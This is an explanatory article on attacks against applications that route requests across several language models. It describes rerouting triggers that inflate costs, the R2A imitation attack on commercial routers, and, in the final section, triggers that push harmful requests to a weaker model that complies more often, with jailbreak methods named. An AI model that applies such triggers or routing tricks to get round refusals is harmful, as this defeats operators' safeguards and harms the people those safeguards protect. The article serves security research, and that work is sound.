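# Attacks on applications that route requests across several language models

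## How one application uses several models, and where it can be attacked

A chatbot, coding assistant or search tool built on large language models often uses several of them, sometimes from competing companies. The user sees one interface, while a mechanism behind it chooses which model answers each request. A major reason is cost. The most capable models tend to be the most expensive, and a question about opening hours does not need one, so operators save money by reserving them for hard requests. Operators also want a backup for when a provider is overloaded, and some models are better at particular tasks.

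An attacker can target the model that answers a request or the mechanism that picks that model. Models differ in what they refuse and in how readily they follow stray instructions, so an attack that fails on one may work on another.

An application's underlying models are the language models it calls to produce its answers. The front end is the part that receives input from users and documents, and it stays the same whichever underlying model answers. A router reads a request and chooses the underlying model for it. A gateway is a service that forwards requests to several model providers through one interface, and it may also choose the model. The routers inside mixture-of-experts models are different because they choose parts of a single network.

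### The path of a request

Suppose a customer uploads a hotel brochure to the assistant on a travel agency's website and asks which rooms allow dogs. The front end combines several texts into one prompt. First comes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions (discuss only travel, never promise a refund), then the customer's question, the text of the brochure and perhaps the earlier conversation. The system prompt is usually the largest part. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from the monitoring company's customers, estimates that system prompts made up 69% of models' input in March 2026.

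The model receives all of this as one sequence of text. Markers show which part came from whom, but nothing forces the model to treat the brochure only as information. An attacker therefore needs to write only part of the prompt. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker with this partial control, and point out that the assumption fits chatbots, coding assistants and writing assistants.

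Next, a router picks the model, and it may process less text than the model will. One example is Auto, the automatic mode of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Its router computes scores from the text of the user's message, according to *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default* (Masseboeuf, 2026), an engineer's account of three days of measurements at the tyre maker Michelin. If the travel agency's router works the same way, a sentence hidden in the brochure cannot affect its choice of model, but the router also cannot detect the sentence and pick a more careful model.

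The chosen model then either answers or calls a tool. To call a tool, it writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, such as a hotel and a date. The application runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls a model again. One question may take three or four such rounds, and designs differ on whether the router chooses a model again each time. The gateway software LiteLLM has a setting that runs the classifier only when the user asks something new and keeps its choice for the rounds that follow. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* warns that switching models mid-session has raised costs without much gain in quality.

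These savings are sensible, but they mean that a web page or tool result that arrives halfway through a task is read by a model that the router chose for the opening question. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that practitioners raised a related doubt about the router that the network company Cloudflare released in October 2026, asking how its estimate of the stakes stays accurate over a long session.

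Some applications also use two models in series. In Adobe's marketing agent, a cheaper model selects the relevant context before a larger one receives the prompt, according to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026). A document in such a system can influence both what the first model selects and how the second responds.

### Four ways to choose the model

Researchers most often study classifiers that predict how difficult a request is before any model answers it. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys the methods. The crudest use surface features such as text length or word rarity. Others train a small model on records of which requests each candidate answered correctly, or ask a language model to rate the difficulty. RouteLLM, one of the systems in the survey, learns from people's votes between pairs of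 answers and estimates the probability that the expensive model's answer would beat the cheap model's.

Commercial routers follow the same pattern. Copilot's router gives each message four scores between 0 and 1, for reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use. Masseboeuf found that the reasoning score determines the price band from which the router picks a model. His first test, a trivial question, scored 0.159 for reasoning and went to a small model, MAI-Code-Flash. Cloudflare's classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. Routers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, InfoQ reports, its router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

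In a cascade, the application first sends the request to a cheap model, and a scorer judges the reply. The application sends the request to a more expensive model only if the reply seems inadequate. Because it decides after seeing a reply, a cascade can correct a poor first choice, which a one-step router cannot do. However, it makes extra calls and usually tries the models in a fixed order. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) instead lets the router stop or pick any untried model at every step.

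To influence a cascade, an attacker has to affect the request and also either the cheap model's reply or the score that reply receives. If the scorer counts a refusal as a poor answer, the cascade passes the refused request to another model, which may answer it.

In many applications, a person chooses the model. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) explains that a Copilot user can leave Auto and name a model for any single response. Administrators decide which models are available and which one is the default. In September 2026, Michelin's administrators changed the default from Auto to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two cheapest models in its catalogue. An operator can also assign models to tasks. Marshall reports that Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses small tuned models for repetitive jobs such as matching freelancers, and larger models for open-ended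 work. The wording of a prompt can't change a selection made from a menu, but if the menu is open to everyone, an attacker who is also a user can pick whichever model suits the attack.

Fallback sends a request to a second model when the first fails or is unavailable. Failures are common enough to plan for. In the Datadog data, 2% of model calls in March 2026 returned an error, and almost a third of those errors, nearly 8.4 million, occurred because the caller had exceeded a provider's rate limit. Some providers also use fallback as a safeguard, sending a request to a different model when a safety check flags it.

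A fallback rule can send requests to a model that the organisation has not approved. GitHub documents that if Auto can select none of the enabled models, it uses GPT-5.3-Codex, whether or not the organisation has enabled that model. Masseboeuf never saw this happen in 644 recorded routing decisions, so the risk may be small, but a security review that covers only the approved models would miss the fallback model.

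Real systems mix these methods. Auto combines a classifier with live data on which models are healthy, stays within the administrator's policy, and uses the last resort when the other methods fail. The same prompt can therefore reach different models on different days.

### The threshold rule

The simplest router chooses between two models: a strong model, which is more capable and dearer, and a weak model, which is less capable and cheaper. A scoring function S turns each request x into a number, higher for requests that seem harder. The operator sets a threshold t, and the rule is:

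- if S(x) ≥ t, send x to the strong model;
- if S(x) < t, send x to the weak model.

The threshold fixes how much traffic each model gets. Take ten requests with these invented scores:

0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.64, 0.79, 0.93

Suppose also that an answer from the strong model costs 10 cents and one from the weak model 1 cent.

| Threshold | To the strong model | To the weak model | Strong model's share | Total cost |
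|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 70% | 73 cents |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 46 cents |
| 0.7 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 28 cents |

Sending every request to the strong model would cost 100 cents. An operator who can afford the strong model for at most a fifth of requests would choose a threshold above 0.64 and no higher than 0.79 for this sample. On a larger scale, operators collect requests that resemble their expected traffic, score them, and set the threshold t to limit the share that goes to the strong model. Shafran and colleagues write that limit as ε and treat it as the operator's policy, under which at most εq of q requests may go to the strong model.

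The guarantee holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. Suppose t is 0.7, and the requests that scored 0.55 and 0.64 are reworded and now score 0.75. Four requests now go to the strong model, and the cost rises from 28 cents to 46, even though the operator has changed nothing and the questions are no harder. A rerouting attack deliberately changes a request so that the router picks a different model, often by adding a trigger, which is text meant to change the score.

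### How common automatic choice is

Routing became widely known in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a group of models behind a router. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many users had assumed it was a single model. A year later, automatic model selection was an ordinary product feature. In June 2026, GitHub made its automatic option, Auto, available on every plan in Copilot Chat on its website and mobile app, with a 10% discount for paying subscribers. From July, enterprises could make Auto the default.

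Use of several models is widespread. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more (the company's press release gives 69%). F5, which sells traffic-management and security products, found in its 2026 survey that organisations operate or evaluate seven models on average, according to Help Net Security's *Multi-model AI is creating a routing headache for enterprises* (2026). The same research found that 52% of organisations chain or orchestrate several models, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). Datadog and F5 both sell tools for managing this complexity, and Datadog's sample consists of its own customers. None of these figures measures how many requests a router assigned, and a firm with three models may have connected each one to a separate product. It is unclear how much traffic is routed automatically, and some organisations,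 such as Michelin, have tried automatic routing and stepped back from it.

The pool also changes. Data from the gateway of Vercel, a cloud platform, suggest that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. In the October 2026 VentureBeat survey that Marshall describes, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 45% said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. Engineers tailor prompts and tools to how one model behaves, and its replacement behaves differently. The survey did not cover security, but there is little reason to think that a safety instruction tuned to the old model carries over any better than the rest of the prompt.

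### Terms for attacks

A safety judgement is a decision about whether to refuse or restrict a request. The answering model may make it, as a result of its training, or a separate classifier may. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For example, suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. If the model declines a direct request but names the murderer when a reader frames the request indirectly, the indirect request is a jailbreak.

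Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an application processes, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the application's own input field. For example, someone might get a translation app to write a poem by telling it to do that instead of translating. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, a web page or the description of a tool. A hotel could carry out an indirect injection by adding a line to its brochure that tells AI assistants to praise its swimming pool. A customer who asks an assistant about dogs might then read praise for the pool, and may never learn that the brochure caused it.

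Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, since injected text can contain a jailbreak, but they exploit different weaknesses. A model would not refuse a user's request to praise a swimming pool, but it goes wrong if it does so because of an instruction in a brochure.

An attack transfers when it is developed on one model or router and also works on another. For example, if the hotel tested its line on one company's model and the travel agency's assistant runs on a different one, the line has transferred if the assistant still calls the pool legendary.

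Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the target's internal parameters. Someone with a copy of a router, including its scoring function and threshold, can work out where it will send any sentence without querying the target. A black-box attacker lacks those parameters and has to experiment or guess. In a harmless experiment of this kind, Masseboeuf repeatedly sent Copilot the same sentences, varying the prefixes, filler, technical vocabulary and language to observe the effects. He could also see the four scores in Copilot's log, whereas a stricter black box would show only the answer. Shafran and colleagues use "black-box" differently, for an attacker who never queries the target beforehand and develops the attack on another router, a surrogate, in the hope that it will transfer.

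Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. If the hotel's line works in 12 out of 50 conversations, its rate is 24%. Rates from different studies are not directly comparable because each study sets its own goal, and getting the model to mention the pool is easier than getting the customer to book a room.

### What an attacker can try

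The most familiar attack is a jailbreak, which overcomes the safety judgement of the model that answers. Whether it works depends heavily on the particular model, because each developer trains refusals differently. A router makes jailbreaking harder by hiding which model will answer, but it often does not hide this well. Copilot, for example, shows the model's name with each response, so an attacker can see which model to prepare for.

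An attacker can instead try to get the request sent to a less strict model. Depending on the application, the attacker might choose the model from a menu, add a trigger that shifts the router's score, or cause a failure so that a fallback rule takes over. The attacker must know something about how the application chooses a model, and the pool must contain a less strict one, which it may not. Cheaper models are not necessarily less strict, and whether they tend to be has to be measured.

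An attacker can also word the task so that it doesn't prompt a safety judgement at all. Assistants routinely search mailboxes, summarise files and fetch web pages for their users. An indirect injection that requests one of these actions in ordinary language gives the model no reason to refuse, even if the result is that a stranger receives private data. The attacker needs to know which documents the front end retrieves, which tools it offers and where its output goes, more than how the model itself behaves. The front end stays the same when the underlying model changes, so this kind of attack is more likely to keep working than a jailbreak built around one model's quirks, although models differ in how readily they obey instructions in a document.

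Finally, an attacker can target the gateway instead of the models. Cloudflare's gateway offers analytics, caching, rate limiting and model fallback, and Datadog recommends that companies with many models send their traffic through a gateway instead of calling each provider directly. Gateways are convenient because all traffic passes through one place, but this also means that anyone who breaks into a gateway or runs one dishonestly may be able to read prompts, alter answers or quietly substitute a cheaper model. The attacker doesn't need to know how the underlying models behave, and the models' training to refuse harmful requests offers no protection because the attack doesn't involve sending them any.

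## Forcing a router to choose the expensive model

In the ten-request example above, rewording two questions raised the operator's bill from 28 cents to 46. Shafran and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately make a router choose the expensive model for almost any request by putting the same short text in front of each one. In a later attack, R2A, the attacker observes 120 choices by a hidden router and then tailors the text to that router.

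### Control plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues borrow the term "control plane" from computer networking, where it means the part of a network that directs traffic. In an application with several language models, the control plane determines which models run and what text each receives. A router is a simple control plane, and a cascade is a slightly more complicated one.

A control plane has integrity if people who write requests cannot subvert its decisions, for example by pushing the strong model's share of traffic above the operator's limit ε.

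Taken literally, this definition would count a student who submits ten hard physics problems as an attacker, because the strong model's share would exceed the limit even though the router had routed every problem correctly. The experiments therefore matter more for a harder task that Shafran and colleagues also define, in which the attacker must alter ordinary questions so that the router sends them to the strong model, without making the answers worse.

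This attack differs from a jailbreak because the attacker wants an ordinary question answered normally, but by a more expensive model. Training the underlying models to refuse more requests would not help, since the request contains nothing they should refuse.

### Who gains from a rerouted request

One motive is to run up the operator's bill. Shafran and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic to make it unusable. The attacker, who may be a competitor or a vandal, doesn't need to read the answers.

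The other motive is to get the strong model at the weak model's price, which Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.7, ten requests cost the operator 28 cents. If the operator charges 4 cents per request, it takes in 40 cents and keeps 12. A customer who gets all ten requests sent to the strong model still pays 40 cents, but the operator now spends 100 cents and loses 60.

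Arbitrage works only if the attacker's price doesn't depend on which model is used. OpenRouter, a gateway that also offers a router, charges customers the standard rate for whichever model the router selects, so a customer who tricks it into choosing an expensive model through their own account pays more. The more natural victim is an application that charges its users a flat price or a subscription but pays its suppliers a rate that depends on the model.

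### How an attacker finds a trigger

Language models and most routers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The triggers in the main experiments of Shafran and colleagues are ten tokens long. The search starts with ten copies of the same token and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick one of the ten positions at random.
2. Make 32 variants by putting a different random token in that position.
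3. Score the variants with the router's scoring function and keep the best one, or keep the current text if no variant beats it.

Suppose the starting text scores 0.20. In the first round the best variant scores 0.26, so the attacker keeps it. In the second round no variant scores above 0.26, so the text stays the same. In the third round a variant scores 0.35 and replaces it. The attacker keeps only changes that raise the score, and after a few dozen rounds the text might reach 0.92. In the experiments the search settled after 58 rounds on average. On a machine with one graphics processor, it took about half an hour for one router and under ten minutes for each of the others.

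The attacker needs only the scores, not an understanding of why a token raises them. The resulting trigger usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can detect, but the researchers also made triggers that evade such a filter. Searching for the lowest score instead of the highest pushes requests towards the weak model.

An attacker could run a separate search for every question, but each search would take half an hour of computing to save only 6 cents. Shafran and colleagues instead ran the search once, with no question attached, and put the resulting trigger in front of every question. The scores below are invented, with a threshold of 0.7.

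| Request | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the hotel restaurant open? | 0.08 | 0.74 | strong |
| Translate this menu | 0.22 | 0.66 | weak |
| Which rooms allow dogs? | 0.31 | 0.81 | strong |
| Plan ten days in Japan on a tight budget | 0.79 | 0.90 | strong, as before |

A text can score below 0.92 even if it contains a trigger that scores 0.92 alone. Let c be the trigger, x the question and c‖x the two joined together. Shafran and colleagues found that, for many questions and some of the routers, S(c‖x) was lower than S(c), as in all four rows of the table. The trigger still works because the search raises S(c) so far that S(c‖x) usually stays above the threshold. The attacker can add the trigger to every question without guessing which ones need it, because it rarely moves a question from the strong model to the weak one.

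### Results on four open routers

RouteLLM, the research system that learns from people's votes between answers, comes with four routers whose code and parameters are public. They work in quite different ways:

- Similarity-weighted ranking compares a request with past requests and gives more weight to votes on the similar ones.
- Matrix factorisation represents the request and each model as lists of numbers, and combines them into an estimate of how well that model will do.
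- A classifier built on BERT, a small and older language model, predicts which model will give the better answer.
- A fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B rates the difficulty of the request from 1 to 5.

The researchers tested the triggers on 72 open-ended questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. To save money, they used the small open model Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model in most tests and a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They generated ten triggers for each router and averaged the results.

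The researchers set a separate threshold for each router and benchmark so that about half the traffic would go to the strong model. Separate thresholds were necessary because those based on general chat requests sent about 98% of the MMLU and GSM8K questions to the strong model even without an attack. A badly set threshold can evidently raise an operator's costs as much as an attacker can.

The main measure is the upgrade rate, the share of requests originally bound for the weak model that go to the strong model once the attacker adds the trigger. These are the white-box rates, where the attacker built the trigger on the router under attack:

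| Benchmark | Similarity-weighted ranking | Matrix factorisation | BERT classifier | Llama difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| MMLU | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

No request moved down to the weak model. The attack was least effective against the Llama router on MT-Bench, where the strong model's share of traffic still rose from 57% to 88%.

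The attack was weaker when the researchers built a trigger on one router and used it on another. The average upgrade rate fell from 94% to 70%, and on MMLU alone it was 57%. Results varied widely between pairs of routers. On MMLU, triggers built on the matrix factorisation router upgraded 82% of requests when used on similarity-weighted ranking, while triggers built on the BERT classifier upgraded only 16% when used on matrix factorisation. Longer triggers transferred better, with average upgrade rates of 81% for 20 tokens and 84% for 50. Tailoring a trigger to each question often helped but sometimes made transfer worse, perhaps because the search had fitted the trigger too closely to the first router.

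These figures probably overstate the attacker's success somewhat, because all four routers learned from the same set of votes and may share mistakes that an unrelated router would not make. A separate evaluation in *RerouteGuard* (2026) supports the basic finding, with success rates close to 90% against the BERT classifier and similarity-weighted ranking on the same three benchmarks. The paper describes the setting as grey-box, meaning the attacker has partial knowledge of the router.

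For arbitrage, the attack must also improve the answers. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, depending on the router. This is higher than the 57% that Shafran and colleagues report for the strong model alone, so the exact size of the gain should be treated with some caution. MMLU scores hardly changed because the two models were about equally good at it. When the researchers used Llama-2-7B, an older and less capable model, as the weak model, MMLU accuracy rose from 51–59% to 63–66%. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

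So the attacker gains most when the gap between the models is large, which is also when routing saves the operator the most money. The trigger did little damage to the answers, because large language models, unlike these routers, cope well with noise in their input. Sometimes the model remarked that part of the input looked like a jumble of characters and then answered the question.

### Why telling the router to choose the strong model did not work

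A much simpler attack is to say, in plain English, that the request is complex and needs the best model. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions. They wrote two themselves and had Gemini and GPT-4o write the others.

None of the four instructions upgraded any requests on any benchmark against the matrix factorisation router. On GSM8K, all four had the opposite of their intended effect, moving every request that had been going to the strong model to the weak one. Ten random tokens did better, upgrading between 6% and 34% of requests. Against the Llama router, which one might expect to be the most susceptible to instructions, the four upgraded between 0% and 55% of requests, depending on the instruction and the benchmark.

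The instructions sometimes worked, but an attacker could not rely on them because results varied with the instruction, router and benchmark. Under similarity-weighted ranking, all four instructions upgraded every MT-Bench request but only 4–6% of GSM8K requests. Under the BERT classifier, Gemini's instruction upgraded 98–100% of requests, while GPT-4o's upgraded none on MMLU or GSM8K.

The likely reason is that these routers turn text into a score rather than carrying out instructions. A sentence about complexity affects the score only by resembling text in the training data. The score falls if people tend to write such sentences before easy requests, or if the sentence makes a maths problem look like casual conversation. Prompt injection works on chatbots because developers train them to follow instructions, which they don't do with scoring functions.

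This may not hold for newer designs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) treats plain instructions to the router as a real threat. It advises operators to base routing on information the application controls, such as the type of task or the customer's account, rather than pass user text to a router that can relax its own rules. The paper argues this but does not measure it. Still, a general-purpose language model that receives a page of routing rules followed by the user's message is much like a chatbot with a system prompt, and there is no obvious reason it would resist injections better. The closest case that Shafran and colleagues measured is the fine-tuned Llama router, which only had to produce a number.

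### The commercial routers of late 2024

Shafran and colleagues also took their 40 triggers, ten from each RouteLLM router, and tried them unchanged on commercial products using the MT-Bench questions.

Unify let customers set the weights given to quality and cost. The researchers used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one, and chose weights that sent 49% of the questions to GPT-4o. Adding the triggers sent 79% to 91% of the remaining questions to GPT-4o as well, depending on which open router the triggers came from. The cost of the 72 questions rose from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23, or about 1.7 times as much.

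Not Diamond resisted much better. In the main test it sent 82% of the unmodified questions to the strong model, and the triggers upgraded 15% to 21% of the rest, which is two or three of about 13 questions. The triggers also moved 1% to 3% of questions the other way, so the strong model's share rose by perhaps three percentage points at most. The researchers conclude that the attack still works on Not Diamond. This is true in a narrow sense, but an attacker would gain very little, partly because the router already prefers the expensive model.

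OpenRouter's router chose between Llama-3-70b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and normally sent 96% of the questions to Llama. Nine of the 40 triggers moved every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 moved none. The researchers could not explain this all-or-nothing pattern because OpenRouter had published so little about how the router worked. The failures would matter little to an attacker, who needs only one working trigger and can try 40 for very little money. A fourth router, Martian, appeared to ignore the list of models the researchers gave it, so they left it out.

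These results are out of date, because OpenRouter changed its router within weeks of the test. OpenRouter's *Happy New Year! Introducing a new Auto Router* (2025), dated 1 January, announced a version with 19 models and said that the company was testing technology from Not Diamond. In June 2026, OpenRouter's documentation page *Auto Router* described the service as powered by Not Diamond, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter's survey of routing products, reported the same in July. By August, OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* described a different design, which chose models according to what OpenRouter's customers as a group were choosing for similar tasks.

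In the version OpenRouter documented in November 2026, a fast "decision model" rates eleven aspects of each request, including how hard it is and whether a bigger model would help. A routing policy then weighs the ratings against current prices and benchmark results. Customers can choose a cost tier and cap the price of a request. These settings would limit the damage from a rerouting attack even if the router were easy to fool.

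Not Diamond sells a router for coding and claims in *Interactive benchmarks* that the router matches or exceeds the quality of an expensive Claude Opus configuration at 20% to 80% lower cost. But in independent tests of routers in general, *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent routing methods, including OpenRouter's, did not outperform the best single model or reliably cut costs without losing performance. An operator whose router has neither benefit might do better to use one model, which would also remove the risk of attacks on the router.

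### R2A: learning a hidden router from its choices

Unlike Shafran and colleagues' black-box attacker, the attacker in *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, queries the target in advance. This attacker knows which models the router can choose from and can see which one it chose for each request, but cannot see the router's scores or parameters. The attacker may send 120 requests before the attack and may add at most 30 tokens to the end of a question.

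The assumption is realistic for routers that developers buy as a service. Tang and colleagues checked four, from OpenRouter, Switchpoint, Not Diamond and Microsoft's Azure, and all of them disclose the list of models and which one the router chose. OpenRouter will now also report which models its router considered and why it picked one. An ordinary user of an application may see none of this. But if they can guess which router the application uses, they can open their own account with the same service and practise the attack there, provided that the application's settings are similar enough to their own.

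R2A uses the 120 choices to build an imitation of the router. The imitation combines up to five open routers with a small new one that learns from scratch. Each member gives every candidate model a score, and the imitation predicts the target's choice from a weighted sum:

predicted probabilities = softmax(α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α_K z_K)

Here z₀ is the list of scores from the new router, z₁ to z_K are those from the K open routers, and the weights α are non-negative and add up to 1. Softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and the new router until the predictions match the 120 observed choices as closely as possible. If the target behaves like one of the open routers, that router gets most of the weight. If it resembles none of them, the new router has to learn the behavior they don't capture. Because the open routers choose between different models, R2A also learns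 to convert their scores into scores for the target's models.

The attacker then searches for a suffix that works on the imitation. Because the attacker owns the imitation, they can use its gradients to estimate how much each token change would affect the prediction, which is more efficient than trying tokens blindly. The search starts with one question and adds another each time the suffix works on all the questions so far, which favours a suffix that works generally.

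Tang and colleagues report the share of all requests that go to the strong tier. Unlike the upgrade rate, this share includes requests that would have gone there anyway, so the first column of figures below is needed to interpret the others. The figures are averages over six sets of questions, three of which R2A had not used in training.

| Router | No suffix | Shafran and colleagues' trigger | R2A |
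|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 40% | 77% | 89% |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 56% | 88% | 95% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 63% | 87% |
| P2L | 67% | 59% | 74% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 87% | 94% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 44% | 74% |

The older trigger worked well on the two RouteLLM routers and on RouterDC, but it had no effect on GraphRouter and the opposite effect on P2L. This supports the suspicion that transfer within the RouteLLM family was unusually easy. R2A raised the share of queries sent to the strong tier on every router, though on P2L it did no better than a phrase asking the model to reason step by step.

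The comparison is not quite fair to the older method, because Tang and colleagues built its trigger on RouteLLM's similarity-weighted ranking and used it unchanged against the other routers, while R2A had 120 observations of each target. Some of R2A's advantage therefore comes from greater access rather than a better search. Against the BERT classifier, R2A's success rate rose from 58% with 80 observations to 87% with 120. For most routers, going beyond 120 brought little further gain.

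The OpenRouter result is the most interesting because it concerns a commercial product, but it is also the noisiest. The strong tier's share of queries rose from 12% to 89% on MMLU, but only from 57% to 61% on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. On GSM8K, the baseline share averaged 37% over three runs with a standard deviation of 53 points, so the router behaved very differently from run to run even without an attack suffix.

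The timing suggests that this router used Not Diamond's technology, since its candidate models include GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenRouter still credited Not Diamond in June 2026. If so, a later version of the product that had largely resisted borrowed triggers in 2024 failed against an attacker who could study it first. OpenRouter has replaced that router too, so an attacker would have to start again with the new one.

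The price per million tokens on OpenRouter rose by a factor of 2.7 on MMLU and 2.9 on RouterArena, another set of questions. The average answer on RouterArena also became about twice as long, so the cost per question probably rose considerably more. The 120 observations cost $0.98 in total, excluding computing time. At 31.5 seconds a round, the maximum of 3,000 rounds could take more than a day on one professional graphics processor, but the search usually stopped much earlier.

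Tang and colleagues also tried the OpenRouter suffix on GPT-5 in ChatGPT. ChatGPT didn't reveal which model had answered, so they looked for indirect signs using 50 questions. A language model judge preferred the answer to the question with the suffix 64% of the time. They also trained a classifier to distinguish answers written in GPT-5's slower Thinking mode from those written in its Instant mode. With the suffix, the average score for resemblance to Thinking mode rose from 0.41 to 0.69. Real Thinking answers averaged 0.87 and Instant answers 0.23.

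This is suggestive, but the suffix could have changed the answers without changing the model. Part of it reads like a request for an additional task, which might itself produce a longer and more careful reply. Tang and colleagues checked that suffixes don't reduce accuracy when the model stays the same, but they used GPT-4, 30 maths questions and suffixes made for other routers. The judge's preference is also weak evidence, because if the judge chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur about one time in fifteen. The shift in the classifier's score is stronger evidence, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had shown that the same suffix leaves the score unchanged when a user selects Instant mode manually.

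## Sending harmful requests to the weaker model

A trigger can also send requests to the weak model. This can help someone whose request the strong model refuses, because the weak model may answer it.

The attacker could instead try to jailbreak the strong model, but the jailbreak has to suit that particular model. A rerouting attack requires no knowledge of the models except that one answers requests the other refuses.

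### Expected success across several models

Let pᵢ be the chance that a harmful request reaches model i, and cᵢ the chance that model i complies with it. The attacker's expected success is the sum over all the models:

expected success = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

With only two models, let p be the chance that the request reaches the weak one, and write c_w and c_s for the compliance rates of the weak and strong models. Then:

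expected success = p·c_w + (1 − p)·c_s = c_s + p(c_w − c_s)

An attack that raises p to p′ therefore gains (p′ − p)(c_w − c_s). If both models refuse equally often, the attacker gains nothing, however well the trigger works. If the weaker model refuses more often, using the trigger leaves the attacker worse off.

*RerouteGuard* supplies values for these quantities. Its strong model is GPT-4o and its weak model is Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4o complied with 10.4% of a set of harmful prompts and Mixtral with 76%. If the router divides the prompts evenly, the formula gives:

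0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 43.2%

The most effective triggers in the study sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral, which gives:

0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% = 73.5%

The researchers measured 73.4%.

### The measurements

The study distinguishes three threats. Cost escalation is the upward attack already described. In quality hijacking, the attacker pushes difficult requests down to the weak model to make the answers worse. Both threats assume an attacker who intercepts other people's requests and adds a trigger to them, and such an attacker could do plenty of other damage, such as changing the question. The third threat, safety bypass, is more natural because the attacker is a user who adds the trigger to their own harmful request.

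For the safety bypass tests, the researchers took 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, a set that jailbreak researchers often use. They asked each question directly and also in four jailbreak versions, which made 250 prompts:

- GCG adds a suffix of machine-generated gibberish.
- AutoDAN wraps the question in a long, readable template.
- PAIR uses a language model to reword the question.
- DeepInception hides the question inside nested fictional scenes.

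A classifier then judged whether each answer was harmful.

The researchers attacked the same four RouteLLM routers as Shafran and colleagues. They set each router's threshold at the median score of the harmful prompts, so that half of the prompts went to each model before any attack. They made triggers in three ways and averaged the results over ten triggers per method. The score search is Shafran and colleagues' method. The gradient search uses the router's parameters to calculate which changes to the trigger would help, and the researchers could apply it directly only to the Llama router. For written triggers, GPT-4o summarises what a group of suitable requests have in common and turns this into readable text.

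The study calls the last method "box-free" because the attacker is supposed to know nothing about the router. The name is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the example requests with help from the same four routers they then attacked.

In the table, "moved down" is the share of prompts originally routed to GPT-4o that went to Mixtral once the attacker added the trigger. The "predicted" column is the formula applied to Mixtral's share of all prompts.

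| Router and trigger | Moved down | Mixtral's share | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier, no trigger | – | 50.0% | 43.2% | 45.2% |
| BERT classifier, score search | 23.4% | 61.4% | 50.7% | 52.4% |
| BERT classifier, written | 13.5% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Matrix factorisation, no trigger | – | 50.0% | 43.2% | 42.8% |
| Matrix factorisation, score search | 92.4% | 96.2% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
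| Matrix factorisation, written | 62.6% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking, no trigger | – | 50.4% | 43.5% | 45.2% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking, score search | 44.8% | 72.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking, written | 10.2% | 53.3% | 45.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama difficulty rating, no trigger | – | 50.0% | 43.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama difficulty rating, score search | 8.7% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 39.5% |
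| Llama difficulty rating, written | 35.8% | 67.0% | 54.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama difficulty rating, gradient search | 5.5% | 46.6% | 41.0% | 39.0% |

The result depends heavily on the router. Both kinds of trigger diverted more than 60% of GPT-4o's prompts when the router used matrix factorisation, but no attack on the other routers reached 45%. Written triggers would have gained an attacker only two percentage points against the BERT classifier.

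The formula comes within four points of every measurement and is almost exact for matrix factorisation. This suggests that the triggers had very little effect on the underlying models. If a trigger also worked as a jailbreak, success would have risen by more than the change in routing explains.

### Why the prediction is sometimes a few points off

The formula uses average compliance rates, so it assumes that the router's choices have nothing to do with which prompts each model would answer. Here is an invented example with four requests:

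| Request | Strong model complies | Weak model complies |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes |
| B | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes |
| D | no | no |

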